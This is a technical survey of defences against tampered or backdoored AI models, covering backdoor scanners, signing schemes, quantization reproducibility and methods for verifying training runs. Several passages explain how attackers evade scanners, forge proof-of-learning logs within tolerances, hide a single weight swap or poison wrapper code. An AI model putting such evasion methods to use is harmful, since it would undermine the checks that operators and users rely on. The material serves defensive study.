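If a scanner detects 95 per cent of altered models, a clean scan makes tampering about twenty times less likely. If the attacker can evade the scanner completely, models that pass are very slightly more likely to be altered than unscanned ones, because the scanner has removed some clean models and no altered ones. The company usually doesn't know which case applies. Published detection rates are a reasonable guide if the attacker was careless and used a common method, but a poor one if the attacker tested the backdoor against the same scanner.

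A clean result also covers only the kinds of change that the scanner looks for. Passing Microsoft's scanner is fair evidence against a backdoor that was learned from many examples and gives a uniform reply to a fixed phrase. It is much weaker evidence against a direct edit of the weights or a trigger based on a concept, and it is no evidence that the model's refusals are intact. A dormant backdoor may pass the scan before fine-tuning and respond to its trigger afterwards, so a company that adapts a model should scan it again before release.

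Weight comparison misses any backdoor that is already in the trusted copy, because subtraction cancels it out.

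## Hashes and signatures: what they prove about a checkpoint

Studying a scanner can help an attacker evade it, but studying a digest comparison doesn't help anyone alter a checkpoint unnoticed. The comparison works only if the company knows the correct digest.

### Digests and hash trees

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit digest. An attacker would have to try about 2^256 altered versions of a checkpoint to find one with the same digest. A dishonest publisher who wants a harmless and a harmful version with the same digest would need only about 2^128 attempts, because the publisher can alter both files, but that is still far beyond any computer.

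Suppose that the 98 GB checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model consists of eight files, or shards, of about 12 GB each. With a single digest for the whole checkpoint, a machine would have to read all 98 GB to check any part of it. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. The software computes a digest for each shard, joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair:

*H*₃₋₄ = hash(*H*₃ followed by *H*₄)

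To build a Merkle tree for a checkpoint split into eight shards, a program hashes each shard, then hashes the resulting digests in pairs until one digest, the root, remains. If someone then changes a single weight in shard 3, four of the fifteen digests change.

| Level of the tree | Digests | Digest that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Single shards | *H*₁ to *H*₈ | *H*₃ |
| Pairs | *H*₁₋₂, *H*₃₋₄, *H*₅₋₆, *H*₇₋₈ | *H*₃₋₄ |
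| Halves | *H*₁₋₄, *H*₅₋₈ | *H*₁₋₄ |
| Root | *H*₁₋₈ | *H*₁₋₈ |

A machine that knows the correct root can check shard 3 without the other seven. It computes *H*₃ from the 12 GB file and obtains three sibling digests, *H*₄, *H*₁₋₂ and *H*₅₋₈. It hashes *H*₃ with *H*₄, combines the result with *H*₁₋₂ and then with *H*₅₋₈, and compares the outcome with the root. The siblings total 96 bytes and can come from an untrusted source, because a false one would give the wrong root. With 1,024 shards, the machine would need ten siblings. Checking shards separately is useful in large training runs, where each machine loads its own part of the checkpoint. For eight shards, a list of eight digests works nearly as well if the machine trusts the whole list.

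### A digest stored beside its file

An attacker who can replace a file in a repository can usually replace a digest stored in the same place. In the example, the attacker would alter shard 3, recompute the four digests and publish the new root, which would match the altered checkpoint. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) similarly notes that Hugging Face's model pages may list a checksum for each file but give users no certain way to verify it. A digest stored with the file still detects corruption from a damaged disk or an interrupted download.

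A company can keep the digests of its own checkpoints on a system that people with access to the model storage can't change. A publisher with thousands of unknown users can instead sign the digest with a private key. An attacker who replaces the model and its digest can't sign the new digest without that key.

However, the attacker could sign the altered model with a different key and put the matching public key in the repository, and verification would then succeed. Users therefore need to learn the publisher's key or identity from a source the attacker does not control.

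### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a common format for model signatures. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A signing program hashes every file in the model, lists the digests in a manifest and signs the manifest, so one signature covers the weights, configuration, tokenizer and any other listed files. Because the signature is in a separate file, the program doesn't have to modify or repackage the model.

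A verifier checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files again and compares the results with the hashes listed in the manifest. The format supports several kinds of key, and each requires the verifier to know something in advance.

| Method | What the signer uses | What the verifier must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | A private key | The matching public key |
| Certificate | A private key and a certificate that links it to the signer | The root certificate of an authority it trusts |
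| Keyless signing | A login to an identity provider | The signer's expected identity and provider |

A program that accepts any valid signature gives little protection, because anyone can sign a model. It has to require a signature from the right publisher.

### How Sigstore binds a signature to an identity

Keyless signing, despite its name, uses a temporary private key. Sigstore, an open-source project that first served ordinary software, provides the service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that every training pipeline sign its models this way. The training program first proves its identity through OpenID Connect, a standard that many websites use for logins. The identity can belong to a developer or to an automated training job. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links this identity to the temporary key and is valid just long enough to sign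 one model.

A stolen long-term key may let a thief sign models for years. Sigstore makes a stolen key less useful because the thief would have to take over the developer's account or the training job to obtain new certificates. However, an insider who controls the job can still sign an altered model.

Sigstore also records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public record designed so that nobody can secretly remove or change old entries. The publisher stores a proof of inclusion with the model to show that the log contains the signature. A verifier checks this proof in the same way as shard 3, by combining the entry's digest with its siblings and comparing the result with the log's root. A log with a billion entries requires about 30 siblings. The verifier can still check the model after the certificate expires, because the log shows that the publisher signed the model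 while the certificate was valid.

According to Sigstore, monitoring the log keeps a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name. This works only if someone watches the log and acts on unexpected entries. A company that publishes three models a year could easily notice a fourth signature, but one that signed a checkpoint every five minutes would add 288 entries a day and need a program to compare them with its training records.

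### SLSA provenance for a fine-tuned model

A signature identifies who vouched for a file but may not describe how the file was made. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of specifications for recording that history. Gan and Ghodsi explain that it lets users verify the inputs, code and metadata behind a piece of software. The records, called attestations, are signed statements about how an artifact was produced.

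For a fine-tuned model, the company's training service would sign a statement containing the service's identity and the digests of the finished checkpoint, base model, dataset and training code. A customer could compare the base model's digest with the one its publisher had signed. If researchers later found a backdoor in that base model, the company could search its signed statements for every model built on it. This would be a considerable improvement on public hubs, where metadata is often missing or unverified.

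The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) treats model signing as a foundation for verifying where a model comes from, and describes three levels of maturity. At the first, organisations sign their models. At the second, they link each model's signature to the signatures of the models and data it depends on. At the third, they use structured attestations that programs can check against a policy, for example one that rejects any model with an unapproved parent.

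An attestation can be false if someone has compromised the service that signs it. With ordinary software, outsiders can often test the claim by rebuilding the program. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites tests in which more than 96 per cent of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux operating system, came out identical when rebuilt. Training is much harder to repeat exactly, so a customer may also want evidence about the training itself. An accurate attestation shows which dataset the service used, but not whether that dataset was free of poisoned examples.

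### Adoption

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and calls NGC the first major hub to offer this. Users can look for a "Signed" badge on the model's page or verify the signature with open-source tools. The badge alone is weak evidence, because an attacker who could edit the page might be able to add one. Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions also download its certificate from the NGC service, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together, unless the user had kept an earlier copy of the certificate or obtained one elsewhere.

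One of NVIDIA's examples is a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Its signature shows that NVIDIA published the copy, but a user would also need a digest or signature from Meta to confirm that it matches the original. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so its signatures don't rule out tampering during training or packaging.

Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (April 2025) that hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle gave no indication that an uploaded model was the one its developers had intended to produce. They recommended signing models during training and verifying them at upload, at deployment and before reuse as a base model. Sigstore suggests that hubs verify signatures at upload and display the result. NVIDIA's signing policy covers only the models it publishes, so it doesn't show how common signatures are among the millions of models on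 Hugging Face.

### The cost of hashing every checkpoint

Hashing takes time because the program has to read every byte. Gan and Ghodsi measured this for GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Saving the model took 34 seconds, and hashing it on a CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. Hashing at every save could therefore make saving take about three quarters longer. At the slowest speed they measured, the 98 GB checkpoint would take almost five minutes to hash, which is the entire interval between saves on the Fire-Flyer training cluster.

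Their system, Sentry, moves the work to the GPU, the processor that trains the model. Hashing a file is usually sequential, because each step needs the previous step's result. Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once and combines the digests in a tree. Its fastest design was 11 to 269 times faster than the CPU. With SHA-256 the gain was smaller, at most 30 times on the main test GPU and 52 times on a data-centre GPU, partly because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. Signing the resulting digest took only 9 milliseconds.

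Part of the speedup comes from hashing in parallel, which a CPU with many cores can also do. A company that hashed its eight shards at the same time on eight cores might finish several times sooner without a GPU, if its storage could keep up. The comparison with sequential hashing therefore probably overstates the advantage of buying or reserving GPUs for hashing. During training, Sentry can also hash the weights before they reach the disk, because they are already in GPU memory. Its fastest design needed 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL, while a simpler version that first copied the weights into one continuous block needed 8.6 GB.

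Gan and Ghodsi tested nothing larger than GPT2-XL. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, consider much larger models, but their figures are best read as estimates. They say that hashing a 100 GB model on a CPU takes several minutes, but they also estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which is only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. For GPUs, they claim less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That could apply only to weights already in GPU memory, because moving 100 GB there would take about three seconds at the transfer speed they give.

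A hash tree saves little work between consecutive checkpoints if training updates all the weights, because every shard will have changed. It helps more when most layers are frozen or the developer trains only a small adapter. The software can then reuse the digests of the unchanged parts, as long as nobody could have altered those parts since it last hashed them.

### Tampering before signing and after verification

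A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since someone signed it. If an attacker alters the weights earlier, for example in memory before a save, the signing program will sign the altered version. Signing early leaves less time for such tampering but can't rule it out, because the program has to finish computing the weights before it can sign them.

If a program verifies a file and loads it later, an attacker may be able to replace the file in between. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. Spoczynski and Melara warn that CPU-based checks create such a gap, because the weights still have to travel to the GPU after the CPU has verified them. Hashing is slow, so companies may save the result of a check for later use, which makes the gap longer.

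The paper's example code has the same weakness. Its loader reads the file once to compute the digest and then opens it again to load the model. An attacker who replaced the file between the two steps could make the loader load an unverified model. The example for saving writes the checkpoint to disk and then reads it back to hash it, so the program could sign a file that was altered in between. A loader can avoid the first problem by reading the file once and building the model from the same bytes it hashed. When saving, the program can compute the digest before it writes the file.

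Sentry closes most of the loading gap by hashing the weights after they reach the GPU. This check comes too late if the checkpoint is a pickle file with hidden code, because loading the file will already have run the code. A company could avoid this by using safetensors or by checking the file's signature before opening it. Sentry also can't detect changes to GPU memory after the check, such as a flipped bit.

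### Templates and wrapper code outside the signature

A signature on the weights alone does not cover the text and code around them. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested an attack on fifteen deployments of language and vision-language models in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*. They changed only the wrapper, a small program that prepares the prompt and processes the answer, and a configuration file that the wrapper reads. The wrapper alters the model's finished answer only when the two parts match, so inspecting either part alone may reveal nothing suspicious.

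The published version needs a secret value on the user's system when the program runs, which would be difficult for a remote attacker to arrange. A simpler hidden condition would not need one but might be easier to find. The attacker in this scenario republishes a reputable model with the new files. Verification would fail if the original publisher had signed the complete set and the user required that publisher's signature. But wrappers often come from example notebooks or separate packages that the model's signature does not cover. The chat templates that Fogel and colleagues altered are easier to protect because they are usually among the model's own files, so the publisher can include them in the manifest.

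### When the model that runs is not the one that was signed

A developer's signature on the full-precision weights does not cover a volunteer's quantized version. The volunteer can sign the new file, but that signature shows only who published it. Someone who added a backdoor during conversion could also sign the result.

Users could check the file by repeating the conversion, but they would need to know exactly how the volunteer had done it. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, two of which contained no GGUF weights. They looked for the information needed to reproduce one file from each of the remaining 198.

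| Information | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Full-precision weights and any calibration data available | 148 |
| Release of the conversion program named on the model's page | 19 |
| Complete record of the build environment | 0 |

The build environment includes the type of processor, the compiler (the program that turned the conversion tool's source code into machine code) and the compiler's settings. These details matter because computers round numbers. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds the product first, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it does both steps in one operation and rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0088. Only some processors combine the steps by default. During quantization, a small rounding difference can make the program choose a different scale for a block of weights, which changes the stored values.

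To find out what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories by the same publisher. Using only the information on the model's page, they could not reproduce any of the four 4-bit files. After adding the rounding setting and, where needed, a list of the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on one type of processor and five on another. They never found the right settings for the eighth file, which came from an older release of the program.

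Making conversions reproducible need not make the models worse. When Liu and Tsai switched off combined rounding, the four types of quantized file they tested came out identical on both types of processor. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, a standard measure of prediction error rose by only 0.06 per cent, which could be due to chance. The calibration data, which show which weights matter most, were harder to reproduce. Recomputing them from the same text gave slightly different values, which changed 141 of the 335 tensors (blocks of numbers) in the finished model. The publisher therefore has to supply the original calibration file and include its digest in a signed record.

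If small differences are accepted as rounding error, an attacker could hide changes among them. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random alterations to up to 0.2 per cent of the weights could pass as honest variation, and a targeted edit to the numbers that represent tokens also escaped detection. They therefore recommend requiring an exact match. An exact match would still not detect an attack in which the original weights behave normally but become harmful after correct quantization, because repeating the quantization honestly would produce the same harmful file.

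### Microsoft and NVIDIA on provenance before behaviour

On 16 October 2026, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA for companies that run open-weight models. As Help Net Security reports, the guidance advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior" by checking a model's cryptographic signature before testing what the model does. Its reason is that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." If a model has no signature, the company should record the model's integrity as an open risk.

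It makes sense for a company to check a model's signature before running safety tests, because the tests are of limited use if it later deploys a different file. Checking a signature also takes much less work than searching for an unknown trigger. But a valid signature doesn't show that the publisher is competent or honest, so the company still has to test the model. If the signature is missing, recording that as a risk is a practical compromise, since refusing every unsigned model could rule out many useful ones. Recording the risk protects the company only if someone then decides what the model may do, for example by keeping it away from passwords and customer data.

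The guidance also recommends monitoring the repositories that distribute a model, because a file that was sound when first downloaded may later change. The companies have since put more effort into testing behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes Model Risk Bench, a set of tools that NVIDIA launched on 1 December with Microsoft and other partners. The tools combine shared definitions of risk with evaluations and further training to correct weaknesses.

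### A minimal protected fine-tuning pipeline

Suppose a company fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter base model over sixty days and saves a checkpoint every five minutes. It can make tampering with the stored checkpoints much harder by combining digests and signatures with ordinary access controls.

The organisation first downloads the base model in safetensors format and verifies the signature against an identity it has confirmed separately. If there is no signature, it records the digest anyway, so that it can at least detect later changes. It keeps this first copy in storage that nobody involved in the training can alter.

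Next, the company limits who can write to checkpoint storage. The training job can add checkpoints but can't overwrite or delete old ones, and the engineers who start jobs can't write there directly. A separate service holds the signing key. Sentry, by contrast, copies the private key into GPU memory, where someone who controls the training machine might steal it.

At each save, the training program computes digests of all the files, including the optimizer state, configuration, tokenizer and template, before it writes them to disk. The signing service then signs a statement containing the root digest, the run name, the training step and the digest of the previous checkpoint. An attacker who has access only to the storage can't produce a valid statement for an altered file, but one who controls the training program can, because the service signs whatever digest that program sends.

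Before every restart, the loader verifies the signature and checks that the signed statement names the expected run and step. Without the second check, an attacker could substitute an older checkpoint with a valid signature, perhaps one from before the safety training. The loader builds the model only from the bytes it has hashed. If a check fails, the job stops until someone investigates, because the signatures would be pointless if the loader automatically accepted an unsigned file instead.

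The company also needs earlier copies to return to if it discovers tampering. Keeping all 17,280 checkpoints would take about 1,700 TB, but keeping one a day would take less than 6 TB. The company can still keep the signed statements for all of them. Sentry uses 558 bytes for a statement with one digest, so the full set would take less than 10 MB. These statements would help investigators establish which version the program saved at each step, even after the company had deleted most of the checkpoints.

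Before release, the company's own service converts the model to any quantized formats and signs each one. The signed record includes digests of the source weights and calibration data, the precision of each part, and the build environment, so a customer can repeat the conversion and compare the results.

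## Proving how a model was trained

A file conversion can be repeated quickly, but repeating a sixty-day training run takes another sixty days on the same hardware. Most customers therefore rely on the trainer's signed account of how a model was made, and that account may be false. Several research groups have tried to develop ways to check these accounts with less computation than retraining requires.

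The claim to check has an exact form. Let θ be the model's weights, *s* the optimizer state, *d* a batch of training data and *f* the declared update procedure. Every step of an honest run satisfies

(θᵢ₊₁, *s*ᵢ₊₁) = *f*(θᵢ, *s*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ)

A complete proof would show that θ₀ is the declared parent, that every batch comes from the declared dataset, that the equation holds at every step, and that the last θ is the released checkpoint. A contractor who wants to save money has to violate the equation at many steps, because skipping one saves almost nothing. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor may need to violate it only once, by replacing the weights with those of a backdoored copy and then resuming the declared training.

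### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues proposed the best-known method of checking part of a run in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer keeps a log of the model's state at intervals, the examples used between those points, a digest of each example, and settings such as the learning rate. To check an interval, a verifier loads the checkpoint at its start, obtains the data from the trainer, compares the data with the logged digests and replays the steps. As *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines it, an interval is valid if

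distance(logged weights, replayed weights) ≤ ε

where ε is a tolerance for small differences. Jia and colleagues wanted verification to cost less than training and to work on different hardware from the trainer's.

The verifier saves money by replaying only some of the intervals. Suppose a sixty-day run has 1,000 intervals and the verifier replays 100 picked at random, which takes about six days of computation. If *k* intervals are altered, the chance of picking none of them is roughly 0.9^*k*.

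| Altered intervals | Chance that the verifier checks none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.4% |

Random checks are therefore likely to catch a contractor who skips a twentieth of the training, but they can easily miss a single replacement of the weights. For a 95 per cent chance of catching one altered interval, the verifier would have to replay 950 of the 1,000. The replays could run in parallel, because each interval starts from its own logged checkpoint, but together they would take almost as much computation as the original run. The verifier could also check the intervals in which the weights changed most. That would make it risky to replace the weights wholesale, though an edit to a few neurons might go unnoticed.

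The trainer must also commit to the log before learning which intervals the verifier will check. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer publishes the root of a hash tree over the checkpoints. Which intervals are checked then depends on a random value generated after the root is published, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain.

### Rounding errors and forged logs

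An honest replay rarely gives exactly the logged weights, because of the same kind of rounding differences that make quantized files hard to reproduce. In training, rounding also depends on the order of addition. If a processor rounds to three significant digits after each addition, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 from left to right, but 1,010 if it adds the two 4s first. Different graphics processors add long lists of numbers in different orders. Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so these differences can build up over an interval.

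The verifier has to allow for such differences, and a forger can exploit this. Suppose the tolerance, ε, is 0.01. The forger writes a log with a tiny learning rate, so that an honest replay moves the weights by only 0.001 in each interval, while the logged checkpoints move by 0.005 towards weights the forger has chosen. The replayed and logged weights then differ by at most 0.006, so every interval passes even if the verifier checks them all. After 1,000 intervals, the weights have moved a distance of 5 in the forger's direction, which is 500 times the tolerance.

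Later work found ways to forge logs that pass the check with less computation than honest training, according to Nguyen and colleagues. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) discusses forgeries whose updates are close to zero. A tighter threshold rejects these, and did not reject honest runs with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual. However, the distance reduces billions of differences to one number, so several checkpoints may fall within the threshold, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out.

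A forger can also lie about the training data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* describes replacing some examples in the log with others that produce almost the same updates. A log that passes verification therefore shows only that the declared examples could have led to roughly these weights, not that the trainer used them.

Nguyen and colleagues tried judging runs by their gradient statistics, which would make checkpoints unnecessary. None of the statistical detectors they tested could distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that copied genuine statistics, and replay accounted for most of their method's accuracy. Their models had at most 500,000 parameters.

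### OVIG and the comparison of gradients

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measured how much a dishonest provider could do within a tolerance. The provider fine-tunes a model for a customer and wants to change its answers to certain inputs. At selected steps it uses

altered gradient = normal gradient + λ × gradient towards the wrong answer

with the largest λ that still passes verification. The table shows the percentage of targeted predictions that changed when the verifier compared weights by distance, in the manner of proof-of-learning.

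| Training steps between checkpoints | Qwen3-4B | BERT-large | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% |
| 400 | 31% | 11% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

Longer intervals between checkpoints need a larger tolerance, which leaves more room for the attack. Storing a checkpoint after every step would help with the two language models but would take a great deal of storage.

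OVIG compares gradients instead of weights. Before training, someone runs the declared procedure on several kinds of processor and records how much the gradients differ. During an audit, the verifier replays an interval and computes the gradient on the same batch of data at both the replayed end weights and the end weights the provider logged. The verifier checks typical and extreme differences separately, so that averaging can't hide a large difference in a few places. With this check, the attack changed none of the targeted predictions at any interval length in the table. Honest intervals failed at most 0.433 per cent of the time under fixed settings, and 1.1 per cent with limits measured on a different dataset.

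The attacks did not include a backdoor with a trigger, which may be harder for this method to detect. An edited neuron that stays inactive on ordinary text might hardly affect the gradients on the batch used for the check. Su and colleagues limit their claims to deviations visible in the gradients.

The usual sampling problem remains as well. In their recommended setup for a run of a million steps, a committee of five replays 25 of 500 intervals. By their estimate this adds 14.3 per cent to the computation, but it misses a single altered interval 95 per cent of the time. They rely on a financial deposit, which the provider loses if the committee finds a deviation. If *p* is the chance of detection, *e* the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest provider and *V* the value of an undetected attack, the deposit must exceed about

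(1 − *p*) × *V* / (*p* − *e*)

leaving aside the provider's fee and any savings on computation. In one of their examples a deposit of $493 is enough. But if a backdoor were worth $1 million to the provider, with *p* at 5 per cent and *e* at 0.5 per cent, the deposit would have to be about $21 million. A deposit can deter a contractor from cutting corners, but probably not a government that wants access to one particular customer.

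### The 2023 test of declared training data

In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to check a trainer's data while repeating much less of the training. Language models temporarily overfit to the examples they have just seen, so their error on those examples is unusually low. A verifier with a series of checkpoints can look for this dip to test whether the trainer used the declared data in roughly the declared order.

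In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested this method against three kinds of false declaration, in which a trainer replaced, removed or added examples. The method could not reliably detect added examples, because the declared ones still leave their traces and the verifier doesn't know which others to look for. Su and colleagues had a similar result with their own version of the test on Qwen3-4B, where the attack changed 86 per cent of the targeted predictions, the same share as with no verification. Both groups were comparing the method with their own newer systems, but the explanation for why it misses added data is convincing. This is a serious gap for finding backdoors, because someone who poisons a training set usually adds examples.

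### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma published their system, Witnesses, in September 2026, mainly to make research results easier to trust. A second program runs beside the training program and records every update, including those nobody will replay. It produces a certificate that others can check without repeating the run.

For each update, the program first records a digest of the data batch and short fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer state. The training program then carries out the update, and the recording program takes fingerprints of the results. The fingerprint of the weights, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch, has to be fast enough to compute at every step. For each weight matrix θ, the program computes

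*r* = θ*Q*

where *Q* is a fixed random matrix with few columns, and then hashes the result.

This is hard to cheat because an attacker who changes one weight must change others to keep the fingerprint the same. Suppose a row has two weights, (2, 1), and *Q* has a single column, (0.6, 0.8). Their product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. If an attacker raises the first weight to 2.4, the product becomes 2.24 and the fingerprint changes. To hide this, the attacker must also lower the second weight to 0.7, which restores the product to 2. In general, if *Q* has *l* columns, a change that preserves the fingerprint must alter at least *l* + 1 weights in each row it affects.

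The program signs each record together with a digest of the previous record, so removing or reordering records would break the chain. It uses each signing key only once and then derives the next, so an attacker who stole the current key could not use it to rewrite earlier records.

After the trainer has committed to the result of an update, the program uses a value computed from the record to decide whether to replay it. In the tests, it replayed 1 per cent of updates. The replay starts from the same weights, optimizer state and data, and the program compares the new fingerprint of the weights, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the originals. It runs the same compiled update on the same type of hardware, which avoids many of the rounding differences that cause problems for proof-of-learning. When the trainer releases a checkpoint, the certificate also includes a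 digest of the whole file, so a file swapped in later would not match the certificate.

The program also limits the size of the update procedure. Without this limit, a trainer could declare a harmless dataset and hide the real one inside the procedure's code.

### Tests and overhead

Liu and Sharma tested Witnesses on language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. Replaying 1 per cent of updates detected replaced, added and removed data almost every time when the amount changed was what earlier studies had found necessary for poisoning. They also tried to defeat the fingerprint by training a 100-million-parameter model to change its answers while keeping *r* the same. The fingerprint exposed every altered model they report, and trying to keep *r* constant made it much harder to change the chosen answers without damaging the model elsewhere.

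One method records every update with little overhead. Training the 2.02-billion-parameter model took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. At that rate, a sixty-day run would take about 71 days. These measurements come from a test on two processors, so the overhead may be different for a run on thousands.

The detection rates apply to attacks spread evenly over the run. If *k* updates are false and the program replays each with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance of replaying none of them is 0.99^*k*. This is about 5 per cent for 300 false updates, but 99 per cent for one. An attacker can replace the weights in a single update and declare the replacement as the result. The chain remains unbroken because the next update starts from those weights. The fingerprint prevents secret changes between updates, but only a replay can show that an update was false. Replaying every update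 would detect this attack, but would roughly double the computation. Liu and Sharma's proof gives no better protection here, since its upper limit on the chance of accepting a false update is at least 99 per cent at this replay rate.

### The program that the trainer must not be able to forge

The recording program runs on the trainer's own machine, where a dishonest trainer controls the memory, the storage and the training code. Liu and Sharma therefore put the most sensitive part in an obfuscated program, scrambled so that the trainer can't easily read it or extract its secrets. They assume that the trainer can't imitate, copy or modify this program without invalidating the certificate. If that assumption fails, the trainer could sign a consistent record of training that never took place, and neither the fingerprints nor the replays would detect it.

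The evidence for the assumption is weak. The researchers gave the program to an AI agent running Kimi K3, rather than to professional security auditors, and asked it to produce a false certificate that would pass. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours, but that result is little guide to what a skilled team could do in six months. The program also shares a Python environment with the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma describe their protection against interference there as "best-effort".

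They also propose a stronger design, in which the sensitive part produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. This would remove the need to keep a program secret from the person running it, but the reported overheads are for the other, faster version.

Replaying an update on the trainer's machine may also miss tampering. Rahaman and colleagues' malicious extension, which multiplies the gradients of marked examples, might alter the original update and its replay in the same way, so the two would match. Proof-of-learning and OVIG avoid this if the verifier uses a separate, clean machine.

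### Zero-knowledge proofs of every update

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. A proof of training can cover every update, so even a single false one should be detected. The trainer first commits to the weights and data, then expresses each training step as a set of equations between whole numbers and proves that all the equations hold. The verifier checks this proof without repeating the calculation. One common technique, called sumcheck, reduces a claim about a sum of 2^30 terms (about a billion) to 30 short rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random challenge, and a false claim is overwhelmingly likely to fail.

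Producing such proofs is very slow, for several reasons given in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). The proof has to account for every intermediate value, including the gradients, and it can't use the fast low-precision arithmetic that AI processors are built for. Proving one step of fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 TB of memory in total, and the work fits on a single processor only because the program handles one layer at a time.

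The largest fine-tuning system in their review, VeriLoRA, works on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters but trains only an adapter. Each step takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take between two and four weeks on one data-centre processor. A company might accept this for a short fine-tuning run on a sensitive model, but proving the pretraining of a large model is far from practical. Proving training that updates all the weights is harder still. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, a small image classifier by current standards.

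Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, claim that their system takes much less time, 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. It also proves that every example belongs to a dataset the trainer committed to in advance, and it can enforce quotas, for example on the share of medical texts. The system combines the proofs of all the steps into one that takes less than 200 milliseconds to verify. Xia and colleagues list the size of its base model as not reported, so its speed is hard to compare with VeriLoRA's.

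Even these proofs involve some approximation. Akgül and colleagues replace functions such as softmax with simpler ones and accept results within a stated margin of error. An attacker might try to exploit this margin, as forgers exploited the tolerance in proof-of-learning, but the margin covers one step at a time and should be much smaller than that tolerance.

### Proof of a property of the final model

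Liang and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT, avoids most of this computation by proving only that the finished checkpoint achieves a certain score on a test. The trainer commits to the weights before receiving the test texts from an auditor, so it can't adjust the model to suit them. It then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a text of 512 tokens, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove. The proving time doesn't depend on how long the training lasted.

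A proof of a model's test score is useful if a customer worries that a provider tested one model and delivered another. It does not show how the checkpoint was trained. A backdoored model normally scores as well as a clean one on texts without the trigger, so the provider could produce a valid proof of a good score for it. The auditor could test refusals instead to detect lost safety behaviour, but this works only if the loss affects ordinary requests. A proof of every update shows how the model was trained, but not whether it behaves well.

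### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering what is inside. The processor computes a digest of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A verifier who trusts the manufacturer then knows which program ran. If the whole training program ran inside the enclave and recorded the digests of its parent model and data, the signed result would cover every update, and the verifier would not need to replay any of the training.

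Xia and colleagues call this route fast, but the verifier has to trust both the chip's manufacturer and the software that manages the enclave. Su and colleagues cite recent work showing that AI programs in such hardware can still be attacked through the processor's internal design or the surrounding machine. It is also hard to cover the entire program. In one version of Akgül and colleagues' system, the enclave holds the code that selects the data and enforces the settings, while the gradients normally stay outside. The enclave can then guarantee that the run followed its rules, but the zero-knowledge proof has to show that the arithmetic was correct.

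### The methods compared

The table shows what each method gives a verifier. The overhead figures come from different models and machines, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method | What a successful check supports | Extra cost | Largest model tested | Whom or what the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | All updates are on record, and a random 1% followed the declared procedure | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2.02 billion parameters | The obfuscated recording program |
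| OVIG | The sampled intervals show no unusual gradients | 14.3% more computation, by estimate | Qwen3-4B, mostly with 24.9 million weights in training | A majority of the committee, and whoever measured the limits |
| VeriLoRA | Every update of an adapter was correct | About 1,000 times the step itself | 13 billion parameters, mostly frozen | Cryptographic assumptions and the proof software |
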